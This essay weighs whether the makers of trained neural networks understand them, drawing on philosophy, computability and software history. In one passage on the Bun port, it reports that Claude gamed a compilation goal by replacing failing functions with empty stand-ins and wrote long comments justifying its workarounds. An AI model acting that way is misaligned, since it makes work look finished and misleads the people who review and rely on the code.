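Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, reject this kind of language altogether. They think it is "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to extend mysterianism, the idea that human beings cannot understand the human mind, to machines that people engineered.

Their positive case is that makers know the mechanism of a neural network because they designed and built it. Makers also know what the network is for and which mathematical function they ask it to approximate. The makers of the addition network knew all this before training began. They could have drawn its wiring, listed every operation, and written the function in one line, whereas a neurologist knows nothing comparable about a patient's brain.

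The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta partly agrees. A black box, in the usual sense, turns inputs into outputs without showing how. She holds that neural networks are not literally black boxes, because their builders know so many features of their architecture and workings.

For most learned systems, though, the makers know less about the function than in the addition example. The makers of a face recogniser know that it should match each picture to the right name, but they have no formula for doing so.

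Guest and colleagues also respond to the point that networks surprise their makers. They write that every computational system, "from pendulums to databases", will behave in ways that we cannot predict or control. One of their examples is the double pendulum, a pendulum that hangs from the end of another. Its equations of motion fit on a few lines, yet when released twice from almost the same position, it soon follows two quite different paths. Physicists do not conclude from this unpredictability that they fail to understand pendulums.

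This is a good reply to anyone who treats every failure of prediction as a failure of understanding. It is less convincing against de Regt's criterion, which requires only qualitative predictions. A physicist who cannot predict the double pendulum's exact path can still tell from the equations that small swings will be regular and large ones chaotic, and that without a push the pendulum will never rise higher than its energy allows. The makers of a language model also have a good idea of how it will behave, but they get much of that idea from the task and from trying the model out, and rather little from the equation for a unit.

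Knowing a system's design can still explain a good deal about it. The blog post *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* illustrates this with a system that Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues built in 2013 to play Atari video games. An older method, Q-learning, keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each entry estimates how many points the action will eventually bring in that situation. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries a random one, and updates the estimates based on the results.

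In the table-tennis game Pong, six numbers can describe a situation: the positions of the two paddles and the position and velocity of the ball. The same six numbers almost never recur exactly, so a table listing an estimate for each situation is nearly useless. Mnih and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network, which gives similar estimates for similar situations. Someone who knows this can explain why the system copes with positions it has never encountered, and no longer has to think of it as a digital brain that mysteriously learned to play video games. According to the post, we still lack a mechanistic understanding of how such networks perform their tasks, in contrast to programs whose source code a person wrote. Someone who knows the design can explain why Mnih and colleagues used a network, but not how the network arrives at its estimates.

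### Who gains from the mystery

Guest and colleagues try to explain why so many people say that nobody understands neural networks. They argue that "understanding" is not a technical term in such statements, and that people use it to sell artificial intelligence by making it seem mysterious.

*Reify This* (The Ideas Letter, 2026) argues that large language models "are, in fact, designed". It is responding to Pope Leo XIV, who wrote in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* that current AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built". The essay traces the metaphor to Olah, who sat beside the pope when he presented the document, and suggests that the pope was in effect repeating the AI companies' own marketing copy.

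Companies may profit from awe, but they also profit from seeming to be in control, and a speaker's motive doesn't settle whether the statement is true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also use the metaphor of growth, in their case to argue for experiments. *Reify This* insists that these models are designed, but also claims that nobody can anticipate what they will write. People can design a thing and still be unable to say what it will do next, just as the designer of a board game can't say how a particular match will go.

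Guest and colleagues are more convincing when they warn against what people infer from this gap in understanding. If nobody knows how a network turns a question into an answer, that is no reason to suppose that a mind does it. That inference is mistaken, but the claim that nobody knows may still be correct.

### The engineer's version

Smithers also thought that people can understand systems like ChatGPT, but he argued more from engineers' experience than from the fact that people designed them. In his message of 21 December 2022, he wrote that working out how a complicated system behaves could take more effort than any other part of a software project.

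A few days earlier, Smithers had described ChatGPT as part of a line of technology that began with perceptrons, simple learning machines he associated with Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. He had also asked Benzon what he meant by "know" and "understand", and offered his own definitions. Following the computer scientist Allen Newell, he defined knowledge as a capacity for rational action. He defined understanding as a capacity for forming rational explanations.

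By this definition, building a network is not enough to understand it. Someone who trained the addition network may be unable to explain, from its workings, why it answered 37, while a colleague who had no part in the training can explain it after working out the network's method. Smithers' case therefore supports a different claim from the one about maker's knowledge, namely that understanding comes from investigation, which an outsider with the weights and the right tools could also carry out. Makers have advantages as investigators, because they know what was in the training data and can run the training again with one thing changed, but they still have to investigate.

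### From one unit to many

An argument by Guest and colleagues would make much of this work unnecessary. They compare a single unit to logistic regression, an old statistical method that everyone agrees we understand. Like a unit, it adds weighted inputs and a constant, then turns the total into a probability with a fixed formula, 1 / (1 + e^−total). Suppose a teacher finds that the total for passing an exam is hours of study minus 4. A student who studies for four hours has a total of 0 and a one-half probability of passing. Studying for six hours gives a total of 2 and a probability of about 0.88.

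A network consists of many units that each do roughly this. Guest and colleagues ask what difference it makes to have hundreds or thousands of them if we understand one.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) starts from the same premise and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. An artificial neuron is not mysterious, since it performs a simple operation according to strict rules. But the paper argues that as networks grow, predicting their abilities becomes impossible in practice. It calls this "creation without understanding", though it notes that the phrase is somewhat exaggerated.

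A very small network can test the step from one unit to many. Many staircases have a light with two switches, one at the top and one at the bottom. The light is on when exactly one switch is up, and off otherwise. Logicians call this function exclusive or. Here 1 stands for a switch that is up or a light that is on, and 0 for a switch that is down or a light that is off.

Now take a single threshold unit. It multiplies the first input by a weight w₁ and the second by a weight w₂, adds a constant b, and outputs 1 if the total is greater than 0 and 0 otherwise. To work the staircase light, it would have to meet four conditions:

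| First switch | Second switch | Light | Condition on the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the first and the last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No numbers can satisfy both, so no single threshold unit computes exclusive or, however long anyone trains it. The same holds for logistic regression if a probability above one half counts as "on", because the probability is above one half exactly when the total is above 0. Minsky and Papert made limits of this kind famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

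Three units can detect when exactly one of two switches is up. The first outputs 1 if the sum of the two switches is greater than 0.5, which means at least one is up. The second outputs 1 if the sum is greater than 1.5, which means both are up. The third subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and outputs 1 if the result is greater than 0.5.

| First switch | Second switch | Unit 1: at least one up | Unit 2: both up | Unit 1 minus unit 2 | Unit 3: the light |
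|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three threshold units together compute a function that none of them could compute alone, so a network is not bound by the limits of its individual units. In 1989 mathematicians proved that a network with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) can approximate any continuous function over a limited range as closely as desired, provided the layer has enough units. Knowing what a single unit does therefore rules out very little about what a large network might be doing.

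Anyone who has followed the table understands the network of three units completely and could repair it. The example shows that a person can understand each unit without understanding the whole, but it does not support the claim that nobody can understand the whole.

The reader needed to know the organisation as well as the rule for a unit. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that a mechanistic explanation has to reveal a system's parts, what they do, and how their organisation brings about the behaviour being explained. One can see how a clock is organised by opening the case. In the staircase network, "at least one up, but not both" describes how the parts work together. The makers of a large network know its wiring, but they can't tell from the wiring alone which units work together or on what. Guest and colleagues write that we know the mechanism, and they are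 right about the parts and the rules these follow. People have to find out for each network whether anyone knows its organisation.

There is a parallel in physics. Scientists in the seventeenth century already knew how two billiard balls behave when they collide. Although they were not missing any fact about a single collision, physicists could not explain why heat flows from hot things to cold ones until the nineteenth century, when they derived it from the collisions of vast numbers of molecules.

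A reader's comment under *A Surprising Development* also uses exclusive or, to show how little the makers' theory tells them. In the commenter's puzzle, a few positions in a long string of zeros and ones are chosen in secret, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of those positions hold a 1. A tiny circuit of exclusive-or units can compute this, but the commenter reports that when the examples contain a little noise, training fails to find the circuit unless the network is enormous. Protein folding defeated scientists for decades, but networks learned to predict it. The commenter knows of no definition of simplicity that would make protein folding simple and this puzzle complicated.

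### Whether the data settles the procedure

Guest and colleagues do concede that makers fail to understand the data a model stores, whether exactly or in a compressed form that loses detail. They liken a network to a database. When an archive scans its papers and makes them searchable, a historian wants to know what the documents contain and has no reason to be puzzled by the paper or the search language. They suggest that anything left to learn about a network likewise lies in its contents, which come from the world.

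The main text of *A Surprising Development* expresses a similar view, that "the model is the dataset". It also reports a saying among engineers that if your network surprises you, you haven't looked closely enough at your training data. This is often sensible advice. If a network labels every animal standing on grass as a cow, someone should look through the training photographs before trying to decipher the weights.

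But the same data can yield different networks. The four rows of the staircase table cover every case, and a second network of three units fits them just as well. Its first unit outputs 1 if the first switch exceeds the second by more than 0.5. Its second unit outputs 1 if the second switch exceeds the first by more than 0.5. Its third unit outputs 1 if either of the others does. This network detects a difference between the switches, whereas the earlier one counts how many are up.

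The two networks give the same outputs on all four rows. But if worn switches send 0.6 each instead of 0 or 1, the sum is 1.2, so the counting network detects "at least one up" but not "both up" and turns the light on. The other network detects no difference between the switches and leaves the light off. If unit 2 breaks and always outputs 0, the counting network wrongly turns the light on when both switches are up, while the other wrongly leaves it off when only the second switch is up. Someone who knew all the data but nothing else could not predict any of this.

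The point carries over to larger systems. Suppose engineers train a network on the games of a chess player who always looks two moves ahead. The network may learn to look two moves ahead. It may instead memorise the positions in those games and blunder in new ones. Or it may learn to add up the pieces, with three points for a knight and five for a rook, and choose moves that leave it with a higher total. The game records aren't enough to determine which of these the network learned, because they contain moves but no instructions for generalising from them.

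Guest and colleagues could answer that they already allow for compression, and that a network that keeps its data in compressed form need not resemble a filing cabinet. This is true, but some ways of compressing data go well beyond storage. The writer Ted Chiang gave an example in a 2023 essay that compared ChatGPT to a blurry copy of the web. The best way to make a file of a million worked sums as small as possible, he wrote, is probably to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program. The calculator can then do sums that were never in the file.

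Chiang did not think that the language models of the time had managed this. The addition network comes closer, since it can do sums that were not in its training data. If we describe the network as a compressed form of that data, the compression includes a method of addition, so understanding how the network compresses the data requires understanding how it adds.

The preprint offers another possible answer, that general laws connecting one level of description of a system with another are impossible in principle, for engineered and biological systems alike. If so, people who complain that they cannot get from a network's weights to its thoughts are asking for something nobody could have. That may be a fair answer to someone looking for thoughts, but it gives the chess opponent no reason to stop looking for the procedure, because that search needs no general law. For example, the staircase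 table connects three units in one network with the function they compute, case by case.

The comparison between a learned system and a database is weakest for the search language. The designer of a database's search language decided how it handles each request, and users can look this up in the manual. Suppose the designer secretly extended a database of chess positions so that, whenever it had no record of a position, it searched two moves ahead for one it did have. Users would get more answers and could not tell which came from the records and which from the search, but they could still ask the designer. Training produced the part of a neural network that handles unfamiliar inputs, along with the rest of the network, so its makers have to investigate that part like anyone else.

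## The view that hand-written programs were never fully understood either

The comparison between a network and a database assumes that whoever designs a program can say what it will do, which many programmers would dispute. If people never fully understood the programs they wrote by hand, training has made an old problem worse rather than creating a new one, and the difference between written and trained systems is one of degree. Benzon granted that the programmer's vantage point is often flawed. Logic, the history of software and the recent spread of code written by language models all give this view some support.

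### What a program's text leaves open

In his 1950 paper, Turing rejected the idea that a machine can never surprise people. He traced it to the false assumption that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. He wrote that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had been careless in working out what they would do.

Sometimes careful work is not enough either. Take any whole number above zero. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, triple it and add 1. Do the same with the result, and stop on reaching 1. In the programming language Python, a program that counts the steps takes nine lines:

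```
def steps(n):
    count = 0
    while n != 1:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            n = n // 2
        else:
            n = 3 * n + 1
        count = count + 1
    return count
```

The expression `n % 2 == 0` checks whether n is even. Starting from 26, the program stops after 10 steps, and from 28 it stops after 18. From 27 it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. The German mathematician Lothar Collatz studied rules of this kind in the 1930s, and mathematicians still have no accepted proof that every starting number leads to 1. David Barina reported in 2020 that he had checked every starting number below 2^68, about 295 billion billion, and that all of them reach 1. This is strong evidence but not a proof, because a pattern can hold for a long run of numbers and then fail. A different pattern in the whole numbers, which George Pólya proposed in 1919, first fails at 906,150,257.

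A schoolchild can follow every line of this program, and anyone can explain the answer 111 by writing out the steps. But nobody knows whether the program always stops. A small change can also make it run for ever. If a programmer replaces the plus sign in `3 * n + 1` with a minus sign, a start of 5 leads to 14, 7, 20, 10 and back to 5, so the program never stops.

Turing's work in 1936 had shown, more generally, that no single method can always determine from a program's text and input whether the program will eventually stop. That task is now called the halting problem. Running the program may not settle the question, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day.

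A modern version of the proof supposes that someone has such a method, in the form of a program named `halts`. A second program, `contrary`, takes the text of any program and uses `halts` to predict whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the prediction is that it would stop, `contrary` loops forever. Otherwise, `contrary` stops. When `contrary` runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what `halts` predicts. So `halts` gets this case wrong, however it works, and no program can do what `halts` was supposed to do.

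In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly everything else people want to know about programs. He proved that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, no general method can tell for every program whether it has that property.

For example, no checker can tell for every program whether it calculates a firm's payroll correctly. If one existed, we could use it to find out whether any given program P eventually stops, which no method can do. We would write a new program that runs P, throws away the result, and then calculates the payroll with code known to be right. The new program would be correct if P stops and not otherwise, so checking it would tell us whether P stops.

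Both theorems rule out a method for all programs, but people can still settle particular cases, sometimes with enormous effort. The busy beaver problem, which the Hungarian-American mathematician Tibor Radó posed in 1962, shows how much effort. It concerns very simple machines that read and write 0s and 1s on an endless tape of cells. At each step, the machine looks at the current cell and at its own state, then writes a symbol, moves one cell left or right, and enters a new state. Radó asked how long a machine with a given number of states can run on a blank tape of 0s if it does eventually stop. With five states, the whole program fits in a small table:

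| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, stay in D |
| E | write 1, move right, stop | write 0, move left, go to A |

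Starting in state A, this machine writes four 1s in its first four steps and then turns back over them. It stops after 47,176,870 steps. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found it in 1989, but nobody knew whether another five-state machine ran longer before stopping. Ruling that out meant showing that every five-state machine still running after 47,176,870 steps would run for ever, and there are nearly 17 trillion five-state machines. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, did this in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. Its members wrote programs that recognised common kinds of endless behaviour, then studied the few remaining machines individually. One of these settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 10^51 steps. Whether one known six-state machine ever stops depends on a puzzle much like Collatz's.

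These examples refute the idea that someone who sees every part of a program knows what it will do. But mathematicians picked these programs for their difficulty, so the examples don't show that programmers are usually unable to predict what their programs will do. Programmers at work mostly avoid such loops. A payroll program goes through the list of employees once and stops at the end. When people need certainty, they can write a program in a way that makes its behavior easier to prove. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the roughly 8,700 lines of C code in seL4, the core of an operating system, do what its specification requires. The proof took many years of combined work.

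The theorems also do little to explain what is obscure about a trained network. The addition network always stops, since it carries out the same operations for every input. Its makers know everything it does without knowing its procedure, whereas someone who reads the Collatz program knows the whole procedure and lacks only some of its consequences. These are different failures of understanding, and logicians have shown only the second to apply to both written and trained systems.

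### Programs that outgrew their programmers

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, called the programmer "a creator of universes for which he alone is the lawgiver". The phrase comes from *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, a chapter of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He thought no emperor had ever commanded such dutiful troops. Weizenbaum's programmer stands above the program, as Benzon's does. But a lawgiver may not foresee where his laws lead, and a later chapter of the book discusses programs that nobody understands any more.

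In that chapter he describes large systems that teams of programmers build over many years. By the time such a system is in regular use, many of the people who wrote it have moved on, and nobody left knows all the rules it uses to reach its results. The staff avoid any substantial change for fear of breaking the whole system beyond repair, so it can only grow. *The Limits of Computation*, an article on his thought, points out that many of these systems began as aids to human judgement and became indispensable even though their users no longer understood how they worked. Minsky had made a similar observation in 1967, writing that when a program grows through patches its programmer only partly understands, the programmer begins to hope, rather than know, that it will work.

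The main trouble was the lack of an explicit theory, rather than size. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) contrasted two systems built on explicit theories, Dendral for chemistry and Mathlab for mathematics, with the "enormous patchworks" on which governments and armies relied. If Mathlab's code has no errors, someone who thinks a result is wrong can look up the mathematical theory behind it and dispute that. The makers of a patchwork string techniques together until it works, so a critic has no theory to dispute. His examples of patchworks included systems that selected targets in Vietnam.

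His student Ronni Rosenberg argued in a master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is using it, for what purpose, and by what standard they judge it. An airline's reservation system may be perfectly clear to the clerks who use it every day, because they can predict what it will do, but obscure to the analysts who have to modify it, because they can't change it safely. Both groups can be right about whether they understand the system.

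A program with a clear theory behind it can still produce results that nobody can follow. The lecture slides *What computers shouldn't do*, from the University of St Andrews, illustrate this with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone can know how Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move. It examined up to about 200 million positions a second, so a full account of one move would be too long for anyone to read. Humphreys found the same opacity in computer simulations.

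Patchwork programs are better evidence for the view that the contrast is one of degree. The staff who worked on the systems Weizenbaum described could neither explain the results nor safely change the code, which is roughly the position of someone who has a trained network and its raw weights. But Weizenbaum was criticising how people had built these systems, and Mathlab showed that they could build better ones, whereas the makers of a face recogniser have no theory of faces to build on.

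### Naur and the second team

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that good documentation could not solve this problem. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he held that programmers' main product is a theory of the program, which exists in their minds, rather than the program's text. In this sense of the word, which Naur took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, people have a theory when they can do something and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say which aspect of the world each part deals with and why the part is as it is. When someone wants the program to do something new, they can see how best to fit the change in.

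Naur describes a group, A, that had written a good compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. Another group, B, decided to build on A's work to write a compiler for a slightly larger version of the language on a different computer. B received the full annotated text, much written discussion of the design, and personal advice from A. B then planned how to add the new features and sent the plans to A for review. In several major cases, B had overlooked facilities that were already in the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation, and had instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. The members of A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

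Other programmers later took over B's compiler without help from A. About ten years on, a member of A learned that the original structure was still visible but that shapeless additions had made it entirely ineffective.

On this account, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it still runs and produces useful results. Its death becomes apparent when someone asks for a change and nobody can make it intelligently. The old payroll program that no current employee understands is dead in this sense. Naur held that nobody could re-establish a program's theory from the documents alone, and he advised a new team to discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh.

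Naur's reason was that programmers must recognise how a new demand resembles what the program already does. He argued that people recognise such similarities the way they recognise faces or tunes, without being able to state criteria. But the compiler story shows only that B missed things that were in the documents. A team with more time might have found them. Naur accepted that a team might revive a program at great cost and end up with a theory different from the original programmers'.

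His argument weakens the simple contrast between readable code and unreadable weights, because a person can read every line of a program and still not understand it well enough to extend it. It also strengthens Benzon's distinction. When a program is written, someone normally has its theory, even if that theory is later lost. Nobody ever had such a theory for the weights of the addition network, so nobody could have explained them to Nanda and colleagues.

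Some programmers never try to acquire the theory of what they use. In *Programming with technological ritual and alchemy* (2010), Alva Couch describes how his students at Tufts University built software on top of frameworks, which are large collections of ready-made code, by adapting examples from the internet. He calls a recipe a ritual if it usually works and nobody using it quite knows why. One student always wrote the statement `X=X` before using a variable X. The statement does nothing, but it was extremely hard to persuade him of that.

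Couch once worked this way himself. He had set an exercise in text search with Hadoop, a framework for processing large amounts of data, and found that a new version had made the tutorials useless. He got the program working by finding a recipe for a similar task, guessing at changes and trying them out, but he still didn't know why it worked or when it would fail. He thought this was often the productive way to work, and that fully understanding a framework would help its users about as much as taking a phone apart would help someone use it.

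The students were in a similar position to engineers who try settings until a network trains well. But they lacked an explanation mostly because they chose to spend their time on other things. Hadoop's developers knew how it worked, and anyone could have deleted `X=X` and run the program again.

### A million lines that no person composed

Since the mid-2020s, language models have written a good deal of code that is readable but has no human author. A large example is the Rust version of Bun, a tool for running programs in JavaScript, the main language of web pages, outside a browser. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig and had recurrent memory-handling faults. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude did this in 11 days, with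 up to about 64 copies running at once and Sumner as the only engineer in charge. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

He began by discussing with Claude, for about three hours, how to express Bun's coding patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote this up as a guide. One copy of Claude then translated each file, and at least two others looked for faults without seeing the translator's reasoning. The first complete version did not compile. The copies worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, then through the failures in Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million separate checks. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. A person reading one line a second without sleep would need almost twelve days to read them, longer than the whole project took. Sumner checked that the reviewing copies were catching discrepancies and read much of the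 code himself, though evidently not all of it.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral witness, but some of his account can be checked. Willison (2026) searched the installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which is good evidence that the new Bun was in use. Sumner also lists 19 faults that the translation introduced and his team has fixed.

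The port shows that a program can be readable even if nobody composed its lines. It is weaker evidence that people can do without an author's understanding, because Claude copied a design that people had already worked out. "Anyone who understands the original Zig code understands the mechanically translated Rust code," Sumner writes. The new code is therefore only as intelligible as the old. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, recalls that Sumner produced mediocre engineering in his early work on Bun because he jumped into problems he was not yet equipped to solve. Kelley nevertheless thinks this is a healthy way to learn.

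Sumner prints one short passage in both languages. It includes a comment on why TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, tolerates a certain clash of names, and the explanation begins with "Presumably". Whoever wrote it was matching another program's behaviour and guessing at the reason for it. Claude copied the guess into Rust with the rest of the code. So even in the human version, a programmer could include a line on purpose without being sure why it was needed.

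### Where the theory of a program lives

In *Knowledge as Code*, Monperrus (2026) reverses Naur's view. Coding agents, language models that write and run programs in a loop, retain nothing from one session to the next. He argues that the theory of a program must therefore be kept outside the agents, mainly in the code. He adds that anyone can inspect and test the part of a theory that is in code, which they cannot do with a theory in a programmer's head.

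The Bun port gives him some support. Dozens of copies of Claude shared no memory, yet they produced one consistent program from the old code, a written guide and the tests. Naur's group B had comparable documents and did worse, though that group was extending a design and Claude was only translating one.

But the argument works only if the theory exists somewhere. If agents keep nothing in mind, the theory may be in the code, or nobody may have it, which is what Naur meant by a dead program. Monperrus also concedes that the reasons behind a choice cannot be executed. Programmers record them in comments and names, which running the code does not check. A test can confirm that a bridge program applies a safety margin of 2, but not that 2 was a sensible margin.

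His own data show how far practice can fall short. Over eight months, the agents he used wrote about 1.36 million lines of code. They wrote everything in 41 of his project folders, and 33 of those had no tests. Five of the other eight had tests he could rerun, between 3 and 15 each, and all of these passed. These were one researcher's prototypes, and an industrial team would probably do better. Still, most of these programs had no author who remembered them and no tests to make up for that.

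The essay *Holding A Theory* takes the more moderate position that a program transmits part of its theory through traces a reader can follow. It says language models are unusually good at following these traces but lack a theory of their own, so they tend to extend a program in odd directions, much as group B did. This position fits both the compiler and Bun better than either extreme. Names, the division into files and the tests all carry some of the programmers' thinking. How much depends on how well the programmers wrote them and on what the reader wants to do.

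### Parts that someone can ask about

The best reply to the view that hand-written programs and trained networks differ only in degree is that people divided hand-written programs into parts for reasons, which nobody did for trained networks. Even if nobody understands a whole program, others can ask for those reasons, test each part separately, and repair one part without disturbing the rest.

*Is deep learning a new kind of programming* makes a different argument, taken from a study of computing in particle physics. In a neural network, the number of routes data can take from input to output multiplies with every layer. With ten units in each layer, there are a thousand routes through three layers and a million through six. Petricek writes that the dependencies in an ordinary program may be numerous but do not grow in this way. Yet ordinary programs can also have vast numbers of routes,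 and the number matters only when people cannot consider the parts separately. A tax form with 20 yes-or-no questions allows 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations of answers, but a clerk can still understand the program that processes it because each question adds or removes one item and can be considered by itself.

A fault in the Bun port shows how separate parts make a program easier to correct. Bun keeps a list of long filenames, which grows in blocks. The Zig version set the block size at 2,048, but the Rust version used a placeholder of 64. This cut the limit on the list from about 8.4 million names to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit. The number had a name, `BSS_OVERFLOW_BLOCK_SIZE`, and a comment that described it as a placeholder. An engineer who had never seen the file could find it, work out what depended on it and correct it, with no reason to expect changes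 in unrelated parts, such as how Bun reads web pages. This advantage comes from the division into parts with separate jobs, not from human authorship, since no person wrote that line. The addition network has no such number that its makers could correct to make it work modulo 97.

The reasons behind code are harder to recover when a model wrote it. When Sumner asked Claude to get every part of Bun to compile, it replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. It also began writing suspiciously long comments to defend its workarounds. He told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. A plausible comment can defend a bad decision, so readers of model-written code have to rely more on tests than on stated reasons. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of comments by people.

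Weizenbaum's patchworks are the hardest cases for the reply. If the staff cannot change one part of a program without breaking others, they have lost much of the benefit of dividing it into parts, and in practice they may be no better off than the owner of a trained network. But someone wrote each patch to solve a particular problem, and an investigator can try to identify that problem from old correspondence, the dates of the changes or the code itself.

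So the predictability of written programs and networks differs only in degree, and some written programs are less predictable than some networks. But somebody or something gave each part of a written program a job, even if Claude translated the program, and a reader can hope to find out what that job is. The makers of a network didn't assign jobs to individual weights. Training may still have produced groups of weights that do separate jobs, but people would have to discover those groups, and there is no guarantee that they exist.

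## The view that makers understand some levels and not others

Someone repairing a program needs to know what each part does, but they can know what the program is for without knowing this. Some people therefore think that makers understand a learned system at some levels of description but not at others, and that the two sides in the dispute have been talking about different levels.

### Marr's levels and a chess engine

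The British neuroscientist David Marr set out the best-known scheme of this kind in *Vision* (1982). He thought a full account of any information-processing system must cover three levels. The computational level covers what the system does and why that suits its surroundings, the algorithmic level covers how it represents information and what steps it takes, and the implementational level covers which physical parts carry out those steps.

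He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate the levels with a supermarket cash register, as Marr did. The register adds prices. It may store them as decimal or binary numbers, and with decimals it may add the rightmost digits first and carry to the left. Gears or a silicon chip can do this.

The algorithmic level matters more in a chess engine. Most strong engines now contain a neural network, but for decades people wrote the whole program by hand. At the computational level, a handwritten engine receives a position and picks a move, aiming to win. At the implementational level, it consists of code in a language such as C++ and the chip that runs it. The algorithmic level is the procedure it uses to pick the move. A simple engine lists all its legal moves, then all the replies to each, and finally all its own answers to each reply. It scores the resulting positions by counting pieces,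 then works back to the most promising first move, assuming that both players will choose what is best for them. With about 30 legal moves in each position, it has to examine 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 lines of play. Searching one move further would raise this to 810,000, so the programmer has to set a limit.

An opponent who knows the limit can exploit it. Suppose the opponent offers a pawn, and if the engine takes it on move one, it will lose its queen on move four. The engine's search ends at move three, so it takes the pawn. On its next turn the search reaches the loss, but by then no move can prevent it.

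Another engine might rely on a huge store of positions, with a good move for each, instead of searching. The same trap would fail if the store covered it. The opponent would do better to play odd moves until the game left the stored positions. Someone who knew only that both programs play chess and which chips they run on could not tell which plan to use.

The levels do affect one another. If the programmer limits the engine's thinking time instead of its depth, the engine will search deeper on a faster chip, so the trap that worked on an old computer may fail on a new one.

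### What makers know about a trained network

Engineers who train a network on chess games know the task they set it and the arithmetic of every unit, but not whether it searches ahead or relies on stored positions. In its simplest form, the view is that makers know the top and bottom levels but not the middle one. This is compatible with most of what Guest and colleagues claim for makers, because a network's design and intended function belong to the levels makers know.

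Knowing the bottom level completely does not mean understanding the middle one. He and colleagues mention the worm *C. elegans*, whose neurons and connections biologists have mapped in full, but the map was not enough to explain how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, one could write out a whole language model as one mathematical function, and the formula would be useless for explaining what the model did in a particular context. The paper calls the mistake of treating such a description as an explanation the "Re-description Fallacy". People also commit it when they say that a model merely predicts the next word and think they have explained how it does so.

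The makers' knowledge of the top level is also less secure than it looks. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) divides that level into two questions: *what* a system does, meaning which output it gives for each input, and *why* it does so, meaning which regularity in the world its outputs follow. He retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network trained to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones in photographs. The friendly tanks all stood in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network had learned to sort the pictures by weather. Its makers knew what task they had set, but they were wrong about which task it was performing.

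With language models it can be hard even to state the task. He and colleagues argue, for example, that before anyone can find the procedure by which a model deceives people, someone has to define what lying would be for such a system and what would count as success. They think researchers have neglected such questions in favour of questions about circuits.

### Whether there is anything short to know

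In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019), an AI researcher and a neuroscientist, argue that there may be no procedure at the middle level that a person could understand. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and people can teach those lines to students and adapt them to new problems. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels that they grasp how it tells a cat from a dog. They think that understanding has so far always required a compact description. For neural networks, the parts that can be described compactly are the architecture, the objective and the learning rule.

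Lillicrap and Kording compare noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) with Go. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules that makes a Go player unbeatable. Go games of 800 moves with 100 possibilities at each move already number 100^800, or 10^1600. A rule that eliminated half of these would hardly help, because 5 × 10^1599 would remain. They therefore expect a network that plays Go well to be about as complicated as good play is.

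They think recognising objects is similar, because so much of what people know about the world is arbitrary. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, but nobody could have deduced this from a principle. In 2019, researchers who tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not understand even the shrunken networks by reading them.

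If this is right, the makers know the only part of the explanation that is short enough to know. Nobody could ever have had a view from above for tasks like these, so Benzon's programmer would not have lost one.

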